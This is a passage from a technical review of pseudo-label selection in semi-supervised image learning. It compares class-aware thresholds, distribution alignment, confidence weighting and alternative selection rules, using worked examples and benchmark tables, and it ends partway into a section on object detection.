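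Precision may be lower on the unlabelled data, where the classes are unequal. The test set has 1,000 images per class, so these figures correspond to 84 correct predictions and two wrong ones. The unlabelled set has about 4,500 images of the largest class and 45 of the smallest. If both mistakes came from the largest class, the same error rate would produce about nine mistakes in the unlabelled set. FixMatch correctly recognised about ten of the 45 images in the smallest class, so precision would be close to 50%. If the mistakes came from another rare class, precision would remain high.

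CReST makes use of these tail predictions through self-training. After each round, it takes a larger share of the pseudo-labels from the rarer classes. With *L* classes in order of size, the share it takes from class *l* is

$$\mu_l = \left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $N_l$ is the number of labelled images in class *l*. With α = 1/3 and an imbalance ratio of 100, CReST keeps every prediction for the smallest class but only the most confident 22% for the largest. A variant, CReST+, also adjusts the predicted class shares, as described below. The table shows recall on the test set for one choice of labelled images:

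| Method | Largest class | Second-smallest class | Smallest class | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 98.7% | 8.9% | 7.2% | 64.9% |
| CReST | 97.7% | 47.0% | 47.9% | 75.0% |
| CReST+ | 93.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% | 79.6% |

Rare classes gain far more than common ones lose. But with α = 1, which favours rare classes more strongly, recall for the smallest class rose from 55.0% to 71.1% after the tenth round, while seven of the other nine classes got much worse and average accuracy fell by 3 points.

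Guo and Li (2022) propose Adsh in *Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning with Adaptive Thresholding*, which changes the class thresholds instead. Adsh sets the largest class's threshold to 0.95, measures the share of that class's predictions that pass, and sets every other class's threshold so that the same share passes. In the cat and fox example, 87.5% of cat predictions pass, so Adsh would accept the 307 most confident fox predictions. At least 257 of them would be wrong, because the network labels only 50 real foxes correctly. Adsh works well only if the network's predictions for the rare classes are mostly right.

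In *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) similarly object that FlexMatch and Adsh in effect respond to low recall, when thresholds should depend on precision. Lowering the threshold for a class with low recall is safe only if its precision is high. Their method, SEVAL, therefore learns its thresholds from part of the labelled data, but a tail class may have too few labelled examples to measure its precision well.

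Evidence from other tasks supports this objection. *MetaSSL* (2025) reports that in image segmentation, where the number of pixels per class varies greatly, FlexMatch's rule gives rare classes extremely low thresholds, which lead to poor pseudo-labels. *DeCrisisMB* (2023) found that on tweets about disasters, FreeMatch's thresholds produced more pseudo-labels for weak classes, but of lower quality.

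### Adjusting the predicted class shares

Distribution alignment changes the predictions before the threshold applies. Let *q* be the prediction for an image, $\tilde{p}$ the network's average prediction on unlabelled data and *p* the target class shares. The aligned prediction is

$$\tilde{q}_k = \frac{q_k\,p_k/\tilde{p}_k}{\sum_j q_j\,p_j/\tilde{p}_j}$$

Suppose the network gives an image probabilities of 0.70 for cat and 0.30 for fox. Its average prediction is 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for fox, and the target is 0.5 for each. Multiplying 0.70 by 0.5/0.8 gives 0.4375, and multiplying 0.30 by 0.5/0.2 gives 0.75. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.37 and 0.63, so the pseudo-label changes from cat to fox.

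This correction makes sense if cats and foxes are equally common, because the network is predicting cat too often. But if 80% of the animals are cats and the network is calibrated, 70% of the images with this prediction are cats. Changing the labels of all these images to fox would make 70% of the labels wrong.

Alignment also acts like a separate threshold for each class. In this example, an aligned confidence of 0.95 requires an original probability of 0.987 for cat but only 0.826 for fox.

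The original FixMatch experiments show how much alignment can help when the target is right. It reduced the average error from 49.95% to 40.14% on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, and from 11.38% to 9.47% on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. Both settings favour alignment because the classes are equally common and the labelled set has four images of each, which makes the target exact. In a random sample of 40 labels, a class that makes up 1% of the data would be missing about two times in three. Its target share would then be zero, and alignment would remove it from the pseudo-labels.

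The best target may not match the unlabelled data. Li and colleagues argue that it should reflect the test data. Many benchmarks have unequal training classes but equal test classes, so finding more foxes can improve the test result even if it adds wrong labels. CReST+ makes its target more equal by raising each class share to a power *t* and rescaling. With *t* = 0.5, a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1. After one round of training on CIFAR-10-LT, *t* = 0.5 gave 75.1% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for the original shares (*t* = 1). But keeping *t* at 0.5 brought no gains in later rounds, because the pseudo-labels became less accurate. CReST+ therefore starts *t* at 1 and lowers it gradually.

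A newer method puts the target into the training loss and leaves the pseudo-labels alone. Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, add the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prop}} = -\sum_k p_k \log \hat{p}_k(B)$$

where $\hat{p}_k(B)$ is the average probability of class *k* over an unlabelled batch, and $p_k$ is the share of class *k* in the labelled set. If the target is (0.8, 0.2) and the batch average is (0.95, 0.05), the loss is 0.64. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the average matches the target. Unlike the pseudo-label loss, this term uses every image in the batch, including those below the threshold. It can therefore raise the probability of a rare class even when none of its examples pass.

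Class shares vary from batch to batch. A batch of 448 images contains on average about 4.5 examples of a class that makes up 1% of the data, with a standard deviation of about 2. To stop the network from fitting the same target in every batch, a second version of the method draws a new target at each step by simulating a random batch from data with the estimated class shares. The drawn shares do not match those of the actual batch, which are unknown, so this version works by adding realistic noise to the target.

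The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT over five runs. The smallest class has nine labelled images in every column. ReMixMatch is an older method that already uses distribution alignment.

| Method | Ratio 10, 2% labelled | Ratio 20, 4% | Ratio 50, 10% | Ratio 100, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 80.8% | 78.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| FixMatch with CReST+ | 79.6% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 73.0% |
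| FixMatch with proportion loss | 81.9% | 80.4% | 75.7% | 72.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 85.5% | 83.4% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| ReMixMatch with proportion loss | 88.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 77.1% |

The proportion loss improves results in every column, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Akiba and colleagues also report much higher recall for the smallest class during training, with little change for the largest. But they tuned the loss's weight on 5,000 labelled validation images, more than the labelled training set contains in any column (about 370 images in the first and 2,200 in the last). Someone with so few labels could not tune the method this way and might see smaller gains.

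### What the older methods assume

Three older methods also change the predictions. DARP, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2020, adjusts the pseudo-labels to match a target distribution while keeping them close to the network's original predictions. DebiasPL subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of the average prediction from the logits. At full strength, this is the same as distribution alignment with equal target shares. ACR, which Wei and Gan introduced in 2023, estimates the unlabelled class shares during training and compares them with a few preset patterns to set the strength of the logit correction.

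The last column gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, with 1,500 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled images in the largest class. Wei, Sohn and colleagues report the figures for DARP and CReST+, and *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* lists those for Adsh and DebiasPL. Both papers give the same result for FixMatch.

| Method | Assumption about the unlabelled data | Accuracy |
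|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | None | 71.5% |
| DARP | The class shares are known, or the network makes the same kinds of mistake on labelled and unlabelled images | 75.5% |
| Adsh | The same share of predictions is worth accepting in every class | 76.5% |
| CReST+ | The class shares match those of the labelled data | 77.4% |
| DebiasPL | An unequal average prediction is mainly a bias to remove | 80.6% |
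| ACR | The class shares resemble one of the preset patterns | Not in this comparison |

DebiasPL also raised the geometric mean of the ten class recalls from 66.8% to 79.9%. One poorly recognised class can pull this measure down, so the rise suggests that the weakest classes improved.

FlexMatch and FreeMatch did worse than FixMatch in the same comparison, with accuracies of 67.7% and 65.7%. At a ratio of 150, FlexMatch was almost six points behind FixMatch, but in the previous section's test it was slightly ahead at that ratio. The effect of FlexMatch's thresholds on unequal classes evidently depends on the training set-up.

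Guo and Li criticise how DARP estimates the class shares. DARP measures how often the network confuses each pair of classes on labelled images, then uses these rates to correct the number of predictions on unlabelled images. But a network can memorise a small labelled set and make almost no mistakes on it. In the cat and fox example, DARP would then estimate 351 foxes, the number of fox predictions, when there are only 100.

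### Lower thresholds with safeguards

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeMi*, lower the threshold to 0.7 for every class, because many tail images never reach 0.95. They add several safeguards and other changes:

- **Weights:** Uncertain images that pass the threshold count for more. The weight is $1-s+s\,h$, where *h* is the entropy of the prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s* sets the strength of the effect.
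- **Prototypes:** A memory stores the same number of image representations for each class and favours confident ones. Their average is the class's prototype. The distances from an image to the prototypes give a second set of class probabilities, which the method mixes with the classifier's pseudo-label.
- **Images below 0.7:** These get no pseudo-label, but the network learns to give similar representations to their weak and strong views.
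- **Balanced classifier:** A second classifier uses the same image representations but corrects for class frequency.

Using the weights alone would be risky because they can favour labels that are more likely to be wrong. With ten classes and *s* = 0.5, an image with a confidence of 0.70 can count about 1.5 times as much as one at 0.99. The prototypes can soften such a label. For example, if the classifier's hard label is cat and the prototypes give 0.3 to cat and 0.7 to fox, averaging the two equally gives a new target of 0.65 cat and 0.35 fox. The prototypes have little influence early in training, when the representations are still poor.

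On CIFAR-10-LT with a ratio of 100 and 500 labelled images in the largest class, SeMi raised FixMatch's accuracy from 67.8% to 80.3%. Wang, Wang and colleagues also combined FixMatch with two older methods, ABC, which adds a balanced classifier, and DASO, which adds prototype-based labels. This combination reached 80.1%. Across four CIFAR-10-LT settings with matching class shares, SeMi beat it by only 0.1 to 2.7 points, so most of SeMi's gain over FixMatch probably doesn't come from the lower threshold.

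Removing parts of SeMi points the same way. The first column uses CIFAR-10-LT, and the second uses an unequal version of STL-10 whose unlabelled class shares are unknown:

| Version | CIFAR-10-LT | STL-10-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.1% | 75.6% |
| Without mining and weighting of uncertain images | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Without prototype labels | 79.5% | 73.2% |
| Without balanced classifier | 76.4% | 70.3% |

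The balanced classifier matters most on both datasets. Prototype labels add only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10-LT, so a threshold of 0.7 may work there without them. None of these comparisons varies only the threshold.

*Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Tian, Wei and Zhang, 2025) introduces SC-SSL, a method that gives most of the uncertain pseudo-labels for rare classes to a separate classifier. This "expansive" classifier uses low thresholds for the rarer half of the classes. It shares its image representations with the classifier that makes the final predictions, so the extra labels can improve those representations without training the final classifier directly.

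After a few epochs, SC-SSL estimates the unlabelled class shares and finds the closest of several preset patterns. For the rarer half of the labelled classes, the starting thresholds of the output and expansive classifiers are

$$\rho_b = 0.95 - \frac{c-4}{10}\min\!\left(\frac{\gamma_u}{50},1\right), \qquad \rho_e = 0.95 - \frac{c-3}{5}\min\!\left(\frac{\gamma_u}{20},1\right)$$

where $\gamma_u$ is the imbalance ratio of the unlabelled data and *c* depends on the pattern:

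| Unlabelled class shares | *c* | Output classifier | Expansive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as labelled, ratio 100 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Equal | 5 | 0.948 | 0.93 |
| Reversed, ratio 100 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

SC-SSL keeps the threshold at 0.95 for the more common half of the classes. For each of the other classes, it lowers the threshold by 0.005 whenever that class's bias term exceeds 1 during training, and it never raises the threshold again. The bias term is a constant that the output classifier adds to the class's logit. At test time, SC-SSL removes these bias terms from the logits.

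Tian and colleagues justify the low thresholds with the expansion theorem described earlier, in which *c* measures how far a group of examples extends into its neighbourhood. But they set *c* to 4, 5 and 6 by hand without measuring expansion. The theorem therefore gives little support for these thresholds, and the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

### When labelled and unlabelled shares differ

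Labelled and unlabelled data often have different class proportions. For instance, a hospital might label scans from a specialist clinic but collect unlabelled scans from all its patients. Researchers often test an extreme case in which the largest labelled class is the smallest unlabelled class, and vice versa.

A low threshold for a tail class can be much safer when that class is common in the unlabelled data. Suppose the unlabelled data contains 100 cats and 10,000 foxes, and the network errs at the same rates as before. Accepting every fox prediction now gives 5,000 correct fox labels and about three wrong ones, whereas the same threshold made 86% of the fox labels wrong in the earlier example.

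Tian and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern. When the labelled and unlabelled data had matching class shares, accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT was 79.04% with thresholds fixed at a low value and 84.70% with thresholds fixed at 0.95. With reversed shares, the figures were 86.05% and 86.90%. Accuracy was therefore almost six points lower with the low thresholds in the first case, but less than one point lower in the second.

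Adjusting the thresholds to the estimated class shares did better than both. SC-SSL reached 86.53% with matching shares and 89.97% with reversed ones. Using the wrong value of *c* reduced these results to 84.11% and 88.54%, so a mistaken estimate lowered them by about 2.4 and 1.4 points.

The next table shows SC-SSL alongside ACR and CPE, a method that trains several classifiers for different class distributions. The largest class has 1,500 labelled images:

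| Method | Matching shares | Equal unlabelled shares | Reversed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 76.49% | 81.51% | 68.92% |
| ACR | 84.10% | 93.52% | 89.46% |
| CPE | 84.46% | 93.81% | 87.10% |
| SC-SSL | 86.53% | 93.79% | 89.97% |

FixMatch does worst when the class shares are reversed, but the other three methods do better with reversed shares than with matching ones. They improve because the class with only 15 labelled images now has 3,000 unlabelled ones. SC-SSL improves only slightly on ACR when the shares are equal or reversed. In four tests with irregular class shares, accuracy ranged from 83.1% to 85.2% for SC-SSL and from 82.7% to 83.4% for ACR.

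Wang, Wang and colleagues ran similar tests with 500 labelled images in the largest class:

| Method | Equal unlabelled shares | Reversed shares |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 73.0% | 62.5% |
| DARP | 82.5% | 70.1% |
| CReST | 83.2% | 70.7% |
| CReST+ | 82.2% | 62.9% |
| SEVAL | 90.3% | 79.2% |
| SeMi | 89.2% | 83.5% |

When the class shares in the unlabelled data are reversed, CReST improves on FixMatch by about eight points, because it selects more images from classes that are rare in the labelled data but common in the unlabelled data. CReST+ also aligns the predictions with the labelled shares, which are the wrong target here, and loses nearly all of this gain. The same happened with 1,500 labelled images in the largest class, where accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.9%. The proportion loss also takes its target from the labelled data, so it could fail in the same way. Akiba and colleagues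 acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

On CIFAR-100 with reversed shares and 50 labelled images in the largest class, some corrections gave worse results than no correction. FixMatch alone reached 44.2%, while DARP reached only 36.9% and CReST 39.0%. SeMi reached 51.5%, barely above DASO's 51.0%.

SeMi gains most where tail images are plentiful in the unlabelled data, which fits the cat and fox calculation. The results do not show whether SeMi is better than SC-SSL, because the baseline scores differ too much. On CIFAR-10-LT with matching shares and 500 labelled images in the largest class, FixMatch scored 67.8% in Wang, Wang and colleagues' comparison and 73.14% in Tian and colleagues'.

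### Checking the shares before correcting

The network's estimate of the class shares is least reliable when it has few labels. *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (2026) found that two recent methods that estimate the shares during training became much less accurate when labels were extremely scarce. The unlabelled data may also contain classes that the labelled data lacks, and *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) notes that methods for unequal class sizes perform poorly in that case. Distribution alignment cannot exclude images of these extra classes from its class shares, so it may push some of them into a rare class to meet the target.

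Labelling 100 randomly chosen unlabelled images by hand is a simple way to check whether the labelled class shares are badly wrong as a target. The sample can distinguish a share of 1% from one of 50%, but it cannot measure the share of a very rare class, since a class that makes up 1% of the data will be missing from the sample 37% of the time. The sample may also reveal unknown classes if they are common.

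Checking a sample of the labels that a lower threshold would add, as suggested in the previous section, requires no estimate of the class shares. In the cat and fox example, a sample of 30 would contain about four foxes and 26 cats.

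## Using uncertain examples without a hard cut-off

The fixed, rising and class-specific thresholds described so far either give a pseudo-label full weight or discard it. Some methods instead train on uncertain examples with a lower weight or a softer target. Other methods still accept or reject each pseudo-label, but use other criteria in addition to confidence.

### Weighting by confidence

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, multiply each example's loss by a weight between 0 and 1. For an example with confidence *c*, the weight is

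$$w(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge \mu_t \\ \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{2(c-\mu_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right) & \text{if } c < \mu_t \end{cases}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are running estimates of the mean and variance of the confidences. Examples above the average count fully, and the weight of the others follows the left half of a bell curve. The 2 in the exponent is there because Chen and colleagues divide the estimated variance by four in practice.

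The ten animal pictures from the first section have an average confidence of 0.867 and a standard deviation of 0.153. With those values, three of the pictures get these weights:

| Pseudo-label | True class | Confidence | Weight with a cut-off at 0.95 | SoftMatch weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | fox | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| fox | fox | 0.84 | 0 | 0.94 |
| cat | dog | 0.78 | 0 | 0.53 |

SoftMatch recovers a correctly labelled fox, but it also gives a wrong cat label about half weight. It does not reduce the effect of the confident mistake in the first row.

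Chen and colleagues generalise coverage and label error to weights:

$$\text{quantity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i, \qquad \text{quality} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With weights of 0 and 1, quantity is coverage and quality is one minus label error. For the ten pictures:

| Rule | Quantity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.95 | 50% | 80% |
| Cut-off at 0.84 | 70% | 86% |
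| SoftMatch | 77% | 77% |
| Cut-off at 0.70 | 90% | 67% |

For a given set of predictions, SoftMatch cannot overcome the trade-off between label coverage and label error, despite Chen and colleagues' claim that it does. Any weight that rises with confidence is an average of hard cut-offs. A weight of 0.53, for instance, is what an example would get on average if the cut-off were drawn at random and the example passed 53% of the time. The weights therefore separate right labels from wrong ones no better than cut-offs do. SoftMatch can still help by changing how the model learns, since an uncertain label has less influence on training and the weighting curve adapts as the model's confidence grows.

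Like FreeMatch's threshold, the running mean starts at its lowest possible value, so every pseudo-label has full weight at first. Late in training, the weighting can be strict. With a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.04, a confidence of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.32 and a confidence of 0.90 gets almost nothing. Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that quantity never falls below one half, but they assume that half of the predictions lie above the mean, as they would above the median, and this is only roughly true.

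Replacing the threshold τ with a weighting curve means choosing the curve's shape, and a bad shape can do as much damage as a bad threshold. On SVHN with 40 labels, the weight $1-(1-c)^2$, which still gives 0.75 to a confidence of 0.5, led to an error of 84.11%. A bell curve with a fixed centre and width gave 12.95%, and the adaptive one gave 2.33%. The adaptive curve's settings matter much less. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the error stayed between 4.82% and 4.97% for three widths.

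SoftMatch also adjusts for class shares, using a version of distribution alignment with equal targets. It uses the aligned prediction only to calculate the weight and takes the pseudo-label from the original prediction, so alignment cannot turn a cat label into a fox label. Oddly, this means the weight can depend on the probability of a different class from the pseudo-label. Suppose a network whose average prediction is 0.8 cat and 0.2 fox predicts 0.55 cat and 0.45 fox for an image. Alignment changes this prediction to 0.23 cat and 0.77 fox. The pseudo-label is still cat, but the weight depends on 0.77, the aligned probability of fox.

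### Softer targets and mixed images

*Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by bridging high and low-confidence predictions* (Nguyen and Yang, 2023) introduces ReFixMatch, which keeps FixMatch's hard labels for predictions above the confidence threshold and adds soft labels for those below it. ReFixMatch sharpens each soft label by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, then trains the model's prediction on the strongly augmented image to match the sharpened label.

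Sharpening makes the push depend on how undecided the model is. Suppose the model gives both views of an image the same probabilities:

| Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Sharpened target | Gradient on cat logit | With a hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.46, 0.36, 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.60 |

A nearly undecided prediction gets about a tenth of the push that a hard label would give it. But the push still favours the class with the highest predicted probability, so if that class is wrong, its probability still rises, only more slowly.

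Nguyen and Yang also trained a network on the low-confidence predictions alone. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, its error was 28.88%, compared with 7.47% for ordinary FixMatch and about 77% for a network trained only on the labelled images. With 250 labels, its error was 8.07%, compared with 4.86% for FixMatch. Low-confidence predictions clearly contain useful information. The experiment is weaker evidence about the examples that FixMatch never accepts, because even an easy image counts as low-confidence until the network's confidence passes the threshold.

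*RegMixMatch* (Han, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds on mixup, which appeared earlier as a remedy for confirmation bias. It blends each uncertain image with a confident image of the same predicted class. Suppose the model is shown a dog and predicts cat with probability 0.5, dog with 0.4 and fox with 0.1. Blending this picture equally with a confident cat picture gives a target of 0.75 cat, 0.20 dog and 0.05 fox. The ideal target would be half cat and half dog, so this one is still wrong, but the blended picture now does contain a cat. If the confident cat picture is also a mislabelled dog, the blend contains no cat and the target is worse than the model's original prediction.

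RegMixMatch uses FreeMatch's adaptive threshold for unmixed images, and a second threshold of 0.999 to decide which images have predictions confident enough for the images to be blended with each other. It treats images with confidence below 0.999 as uncertain.

### What these methods gain

The table shows average error rates over three to five runs:

| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch | ReFixMatch | RegMixMatch |
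|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47% | 4.90% | 4.91% | 4.94% | 4.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.86% | 4.88% | 4.82% | 4.83% | 4.21% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42% | 37.98% | 37.10% | 46.12% | 35.27% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 28.03% | 26.47% | 26.66% | 27.28% | 23.78% |
| STL-10, 40 | 35.97% | 15.56% | 21.42% | 28.60% | 11.74% |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.81% | 1.97% | 2.33% | 2.15% | 1.81% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 1.96% | 1.96% | 2.01% | 1.89% | 1.79% |

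SoftMatch improves greatly on FixMatch when labels are scarce, and it avoids FlexMatch's failure on SVHN. However, FreeMatch does about as well with hard cut-offs that follow the model's average confidence, so adapting the cut-off may matter more than making it soft. SoftMatch's advantage over FlexMatch is also uncertain. On STL-10 with 40 labels, Chen and colleagues report error rates of 21.42% for SoftMatch and 29.15% for FlexMatch, but *CoVar* lists 22.40% and 22.19%.

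ReFixMatch helps on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 40 labels but hardly helps on CIFAR-100 with 400, where FixMatch discards the most data. On ImageNet with 100,000 labels, Nguyen and Yang lowered ReFixMatch's τ to 0.7 and got an error of 41.05%, compared with 43.66% for FixMatch and 40.52% for SoftMatch. ReFixMatch's calibration error was 18.09, compared with 20.14 for FixMatch. Accuracy plus calibration error is about 77% for both, so ReFixMatch made the network more accurate without making it less confident overall.

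RegMixMatch has the lowest error in every row, but its use of uncertain images contributes little to that advantage. When Han and colleagues left those images out, the error on STL-10 with 40 labels rose only from 11.74% to 12.30%. Leaving out the blends of images the model was very confident about raised it to 15.56%, the same as FreeMatch. Most of the gain therefore comes from better use of examples that a strict threshold would accept anyway.

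### Repeated predictions and negative labels

A single prediction can have high confidence by chance. Rizve and colleagues' method, UPS, therefore runs the network several times on the same image with dropout on, which makes the predictions vary. Suppose four runs give cat probabilities of 0.96, 0.70, 0.98 and 0.60 for one image and 0.80, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.81 for another. Both average 0.81, but the standard deviation is 0.16 for the first and less than 0.01 for the second. UPS accepts a label only if the average is high enough and the standard deviation is low enough.

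UPS also uses negative labels, which record what an image does not show. If every run gives fox a probability close to zero, the image gets the label "not fox", even if the network gives cat and dog similar probabilities. The loss for a negative label on class *k* is $-\log(1-p_k)$. Suppose the network later gives the image probabilities of 0.36 for cat, 0.34 for dog and 0.30 for fox. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the fox logit by 0.30 and raises the other two by about 0.15 each, so it makes fox less likely while barely changing the relative probabilities of cat and dog.

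Negative labels are usually correct because each one rules out only one class. With ten equally common classes, a negative label chosen at random is right 90% of the time. Negative labels allow training on images too uncertain to pass any sensible threshold, but each label provides much less information than a positive one.

UPS uses four thresholds instead of one, because positive and negative labels each have a limit on probability and another on variation between runs. This filters out mistakes that vary between runs, but every run uses the same learned weights. If the network has learned to classify a certain kind of fox as a dog, all the runs are likely to produce the same mistake. The negative labels then add to the error by ruling out the correct class.

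### Margins tracked over training

*MarginMatch* checks how consistent the model's predictions for each image have been during training. At each step, it subtracts the largest other logit from the logit of the pseudo-label's class, and it keeps a running average of this margin for each image. Suppose two images are both labelled cat with a current margin of 4. If the last four margins were 4, 4, 4 and 4 for the first image and −3, −1, 2 and 4 for the second, the averages are 4 and 0.5. A confidence threshold treats the two images alike, but *MarginMatch* can reject the second because its average margin is low.

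To set the cut-off, the method deliberately assigns some unlabelled images to a made-up extra class and measures the margins that these wrong labels produce. This provides an estimate of the margins of incorrect pseudo-labels without needing true labels. The method applies this cut-off in addition to FlexMatch's confidence thresholds.

An image may have a low average margin because the network has only just learned to classify it correctly, and the method will then be slow to use it. An image that the network has mislabelled since the start has a high average margin and is easily accepted. Tracking margins therefore helps against mistakes where the network's prediction fluctuates, but these are probably not the mistakes that do the most lasting damage.

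### How the remaining probability is spread

Two predictions with the same confidence can differ in what is left over. With ten classes, a network might give cat 0.90 and dog 0.10, or give cat 0.90 and spread the other 0.10 evenly over nine classes. In the first case there is one serious rival. Liu and Liu (2025), in *When Confidence Fails*, measure this with the variance of the remaining probabilities:

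$$v = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne k'}\left(p_k - \frac{1-c}{K-1}\right)^2$$

where *K* is the number of classes and $k'$ is the leading one. A low variance means no strong rival. *CoVar*, which extends their work, combines the two quantities in a score that should be low for reliable predictions:

$$-\log c + \frac{(K-1)^2}{2(1-c)}\,v$$

The prediction with the evenly spread remainder scores 0.11. The one with a single competing class scores 0.51, the same as a prediction with an evenly spread remainder and a confidence of 0.60. With two classes there is only one remaining probability, so its variance is zero and the score depends on confidence alone.

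The largest possible variance penalty in *CoVar* shrinks as confidence approaches 1. *CoVar* describes the penalty as growing stronger for near-certain predictions, and the multiplier does grow, but the maximum variance shrinks faster. The penalty is largest when one other class holds all the remaining probability, and it then equals $(1-c)(K-2)/2$. With ten classes, this is 0.40 at a confidence of 0.90, 0.04 at 0.99 and 0.004 at 0.999. The extra signal is therefore weakest where confirmation bias is worst, when the model is almost certain of a wrong label.

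Both methods treat each prediction as a point with two coordinates, confidence and variance, and use a matrix decomposition to divide the points into two groups. The group with the better average counts as reliable. Predictions better than that average on both coordinates get full weight, and the weight of the rest falls along a bell curve. This avoids having to choose a threshold τ, but "reliable" only means reliable compared with the rest of the image or batch, so the best predictions can get full weight even if all of them are poor.

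### Results for the pixel-selection methods

Liu and Liu designed their rule for image segmentation, and applied it and a confidence threshold to the same predictions on PASCAL VOC. This is a much cleaner test than comparing two trained models. Their percentages, averaged over classes, imply roughly the following counts per 1,000 pixels:

| Rule | Accepted | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 910 | 750 | 160 |
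| Liu and Liu's rule | 876 | 758 | 118 |

Raising the threshold would also have removed wrong pixels, but it could not have added correct ones. The new rule did both, so here it improves on the trade-off between coverage and error. However, the model mislabelled about 199 of every 1,000 pixels, and the rule still accepted 118 of those. In one difficult class, 57.5% of the accepted pixels were wrong, down from 66.6%.

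The effect on the trained model is smaller. The table shows the overlap between predicted and true regions, where higher is better:

| Version | 92 labelled images | 732 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| New selection rule | 73.8 | 79.3 |
| New rule with smooth weights | 74.2 | 79.8 |
| Full method | 76.8 | 80.9 |

Selection adds 1.3 points and weighting adds 1.2. The rest of the gain appears when Liu and Liu also hide patches of reliable pixels, so that the model has to infer them from the uncertain areas nearby. With 92 labelled images, applying the selection rule to each class separately lowered the full method's score to 74.6, perhaps because many classes have too few pixels in an image to form two groups.

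*CoVar* compares its rule with a fixed threshold on segmentation and on whole images. The last two columns are error rates:

| Rule | VOC, 1,323 labelled images | VOC, 2,646 labelled images | CIFAR-10, 1,000 labels | STL-10, 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed τ = 0.95 | 77.03 | 77.97 | 8.75% | 9.78% |
| Same two coordinates, grouped by *k*-means | 77.13 | 78.06 | 7.54% | 10.29% |
| CoVar | 78.94 | 79.81 | 4.75% | 8.74% |

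The gain of about 1.9 points on VOC is several times the standard deviation between runs. But *k*-means, a common clustering method, gains almost nothing from the same coordinates, so the variance is useful only with a suitable clustering method.

The CIFAR-10 column overstates the benefit. An error of 8.75% is very high for a threshold of 0.95, since *CoVar* also lists 5.02% for FixMatch and 5.13% for SimPLE, the method it builds on. The gain over SimPLE is only 0.38 points. The CIFAR experiments also keep SimPLE's threshold of 0.95, so CoVar's method does not replace the threshold there. The gain is much larger on STL-10 with 40 labels, where the error falls from SimPLE's 41.56% to 22.12%, but FlexMatch and SoftMatch do about as well.

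In another experiment on VOC, training on every pixel with confidence above 0.95 gave a score of 77.2. Dropping the confident pixels that CoVar rejects raised it to 78.9, and then adding the less confident pixels that CoVar accepts raised it to 79.8. Rejecting bad confident labels thus helped about twice as much as recovering good uncertain ones. The whole procedure makes each training epoch about 24% slower.

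Both papers report that adding other measures, such as entropy, to the selection rule lowers the score, but these results should not count as independent. Eight of the segmentation scores are identical in the two papers, even though the selection rules differ and one paper reports using the original VOC training set while the other reports using an enlarged one.

### Comparing a new rule with a threshold

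Liu and Liu's comparison on fixed predictions is easy to repeat with a held-out labelled set. A practitioner can apply the new rule to a saved model's predictions, find the confidence threshold that accepts the same number of examples, and count the wrong labels under each. If the counts are similar, the new rule gives the same trade-off between coverage and error as the threshold, and changing τ would be simpler. The comparison is most useful late in training, when the model makes many of its mistakes with high confidence.

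The wrong labels that both rules accept are also worth examining. Dropout runs, past margins and leftover probabilities all come from the network that made the mistake, so they can miss the same errors. The learned confidence scores described earlier are more likely to catch these errors because they are fitted to true labels. If the shared errors are mostly of one kind, such as foxes labelled as dogs, labelling a few more foxes will probably help more than adding another filter.

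## Choosing thresholds for other tasks and for pretrained models

Most of the results so far come from classifying small images, where a threshold of 0.95 is a reasonable default. In other tasks, the best threshold has often been between 0.3 and 0.7, because the confidence score means something different or because rejecting a prediction is itself harmful. With language models, the usual score is agreement between sampled answers, which can rise to 100% while accuracy collapses.

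### Missed objects in detection

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence. In classification, an image whose pseudo-label falls below the threshold adds nothing to the loss. A detector usually still trains on the image, using the boxes that passed, and learns to treat everything outside them as background. A car whose box falls below the threshold is therefore wrongly labelled as background.

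Suppose a street scene contains ten cars:

| τ | Cars with a box | Cars treated as background | False boxes | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
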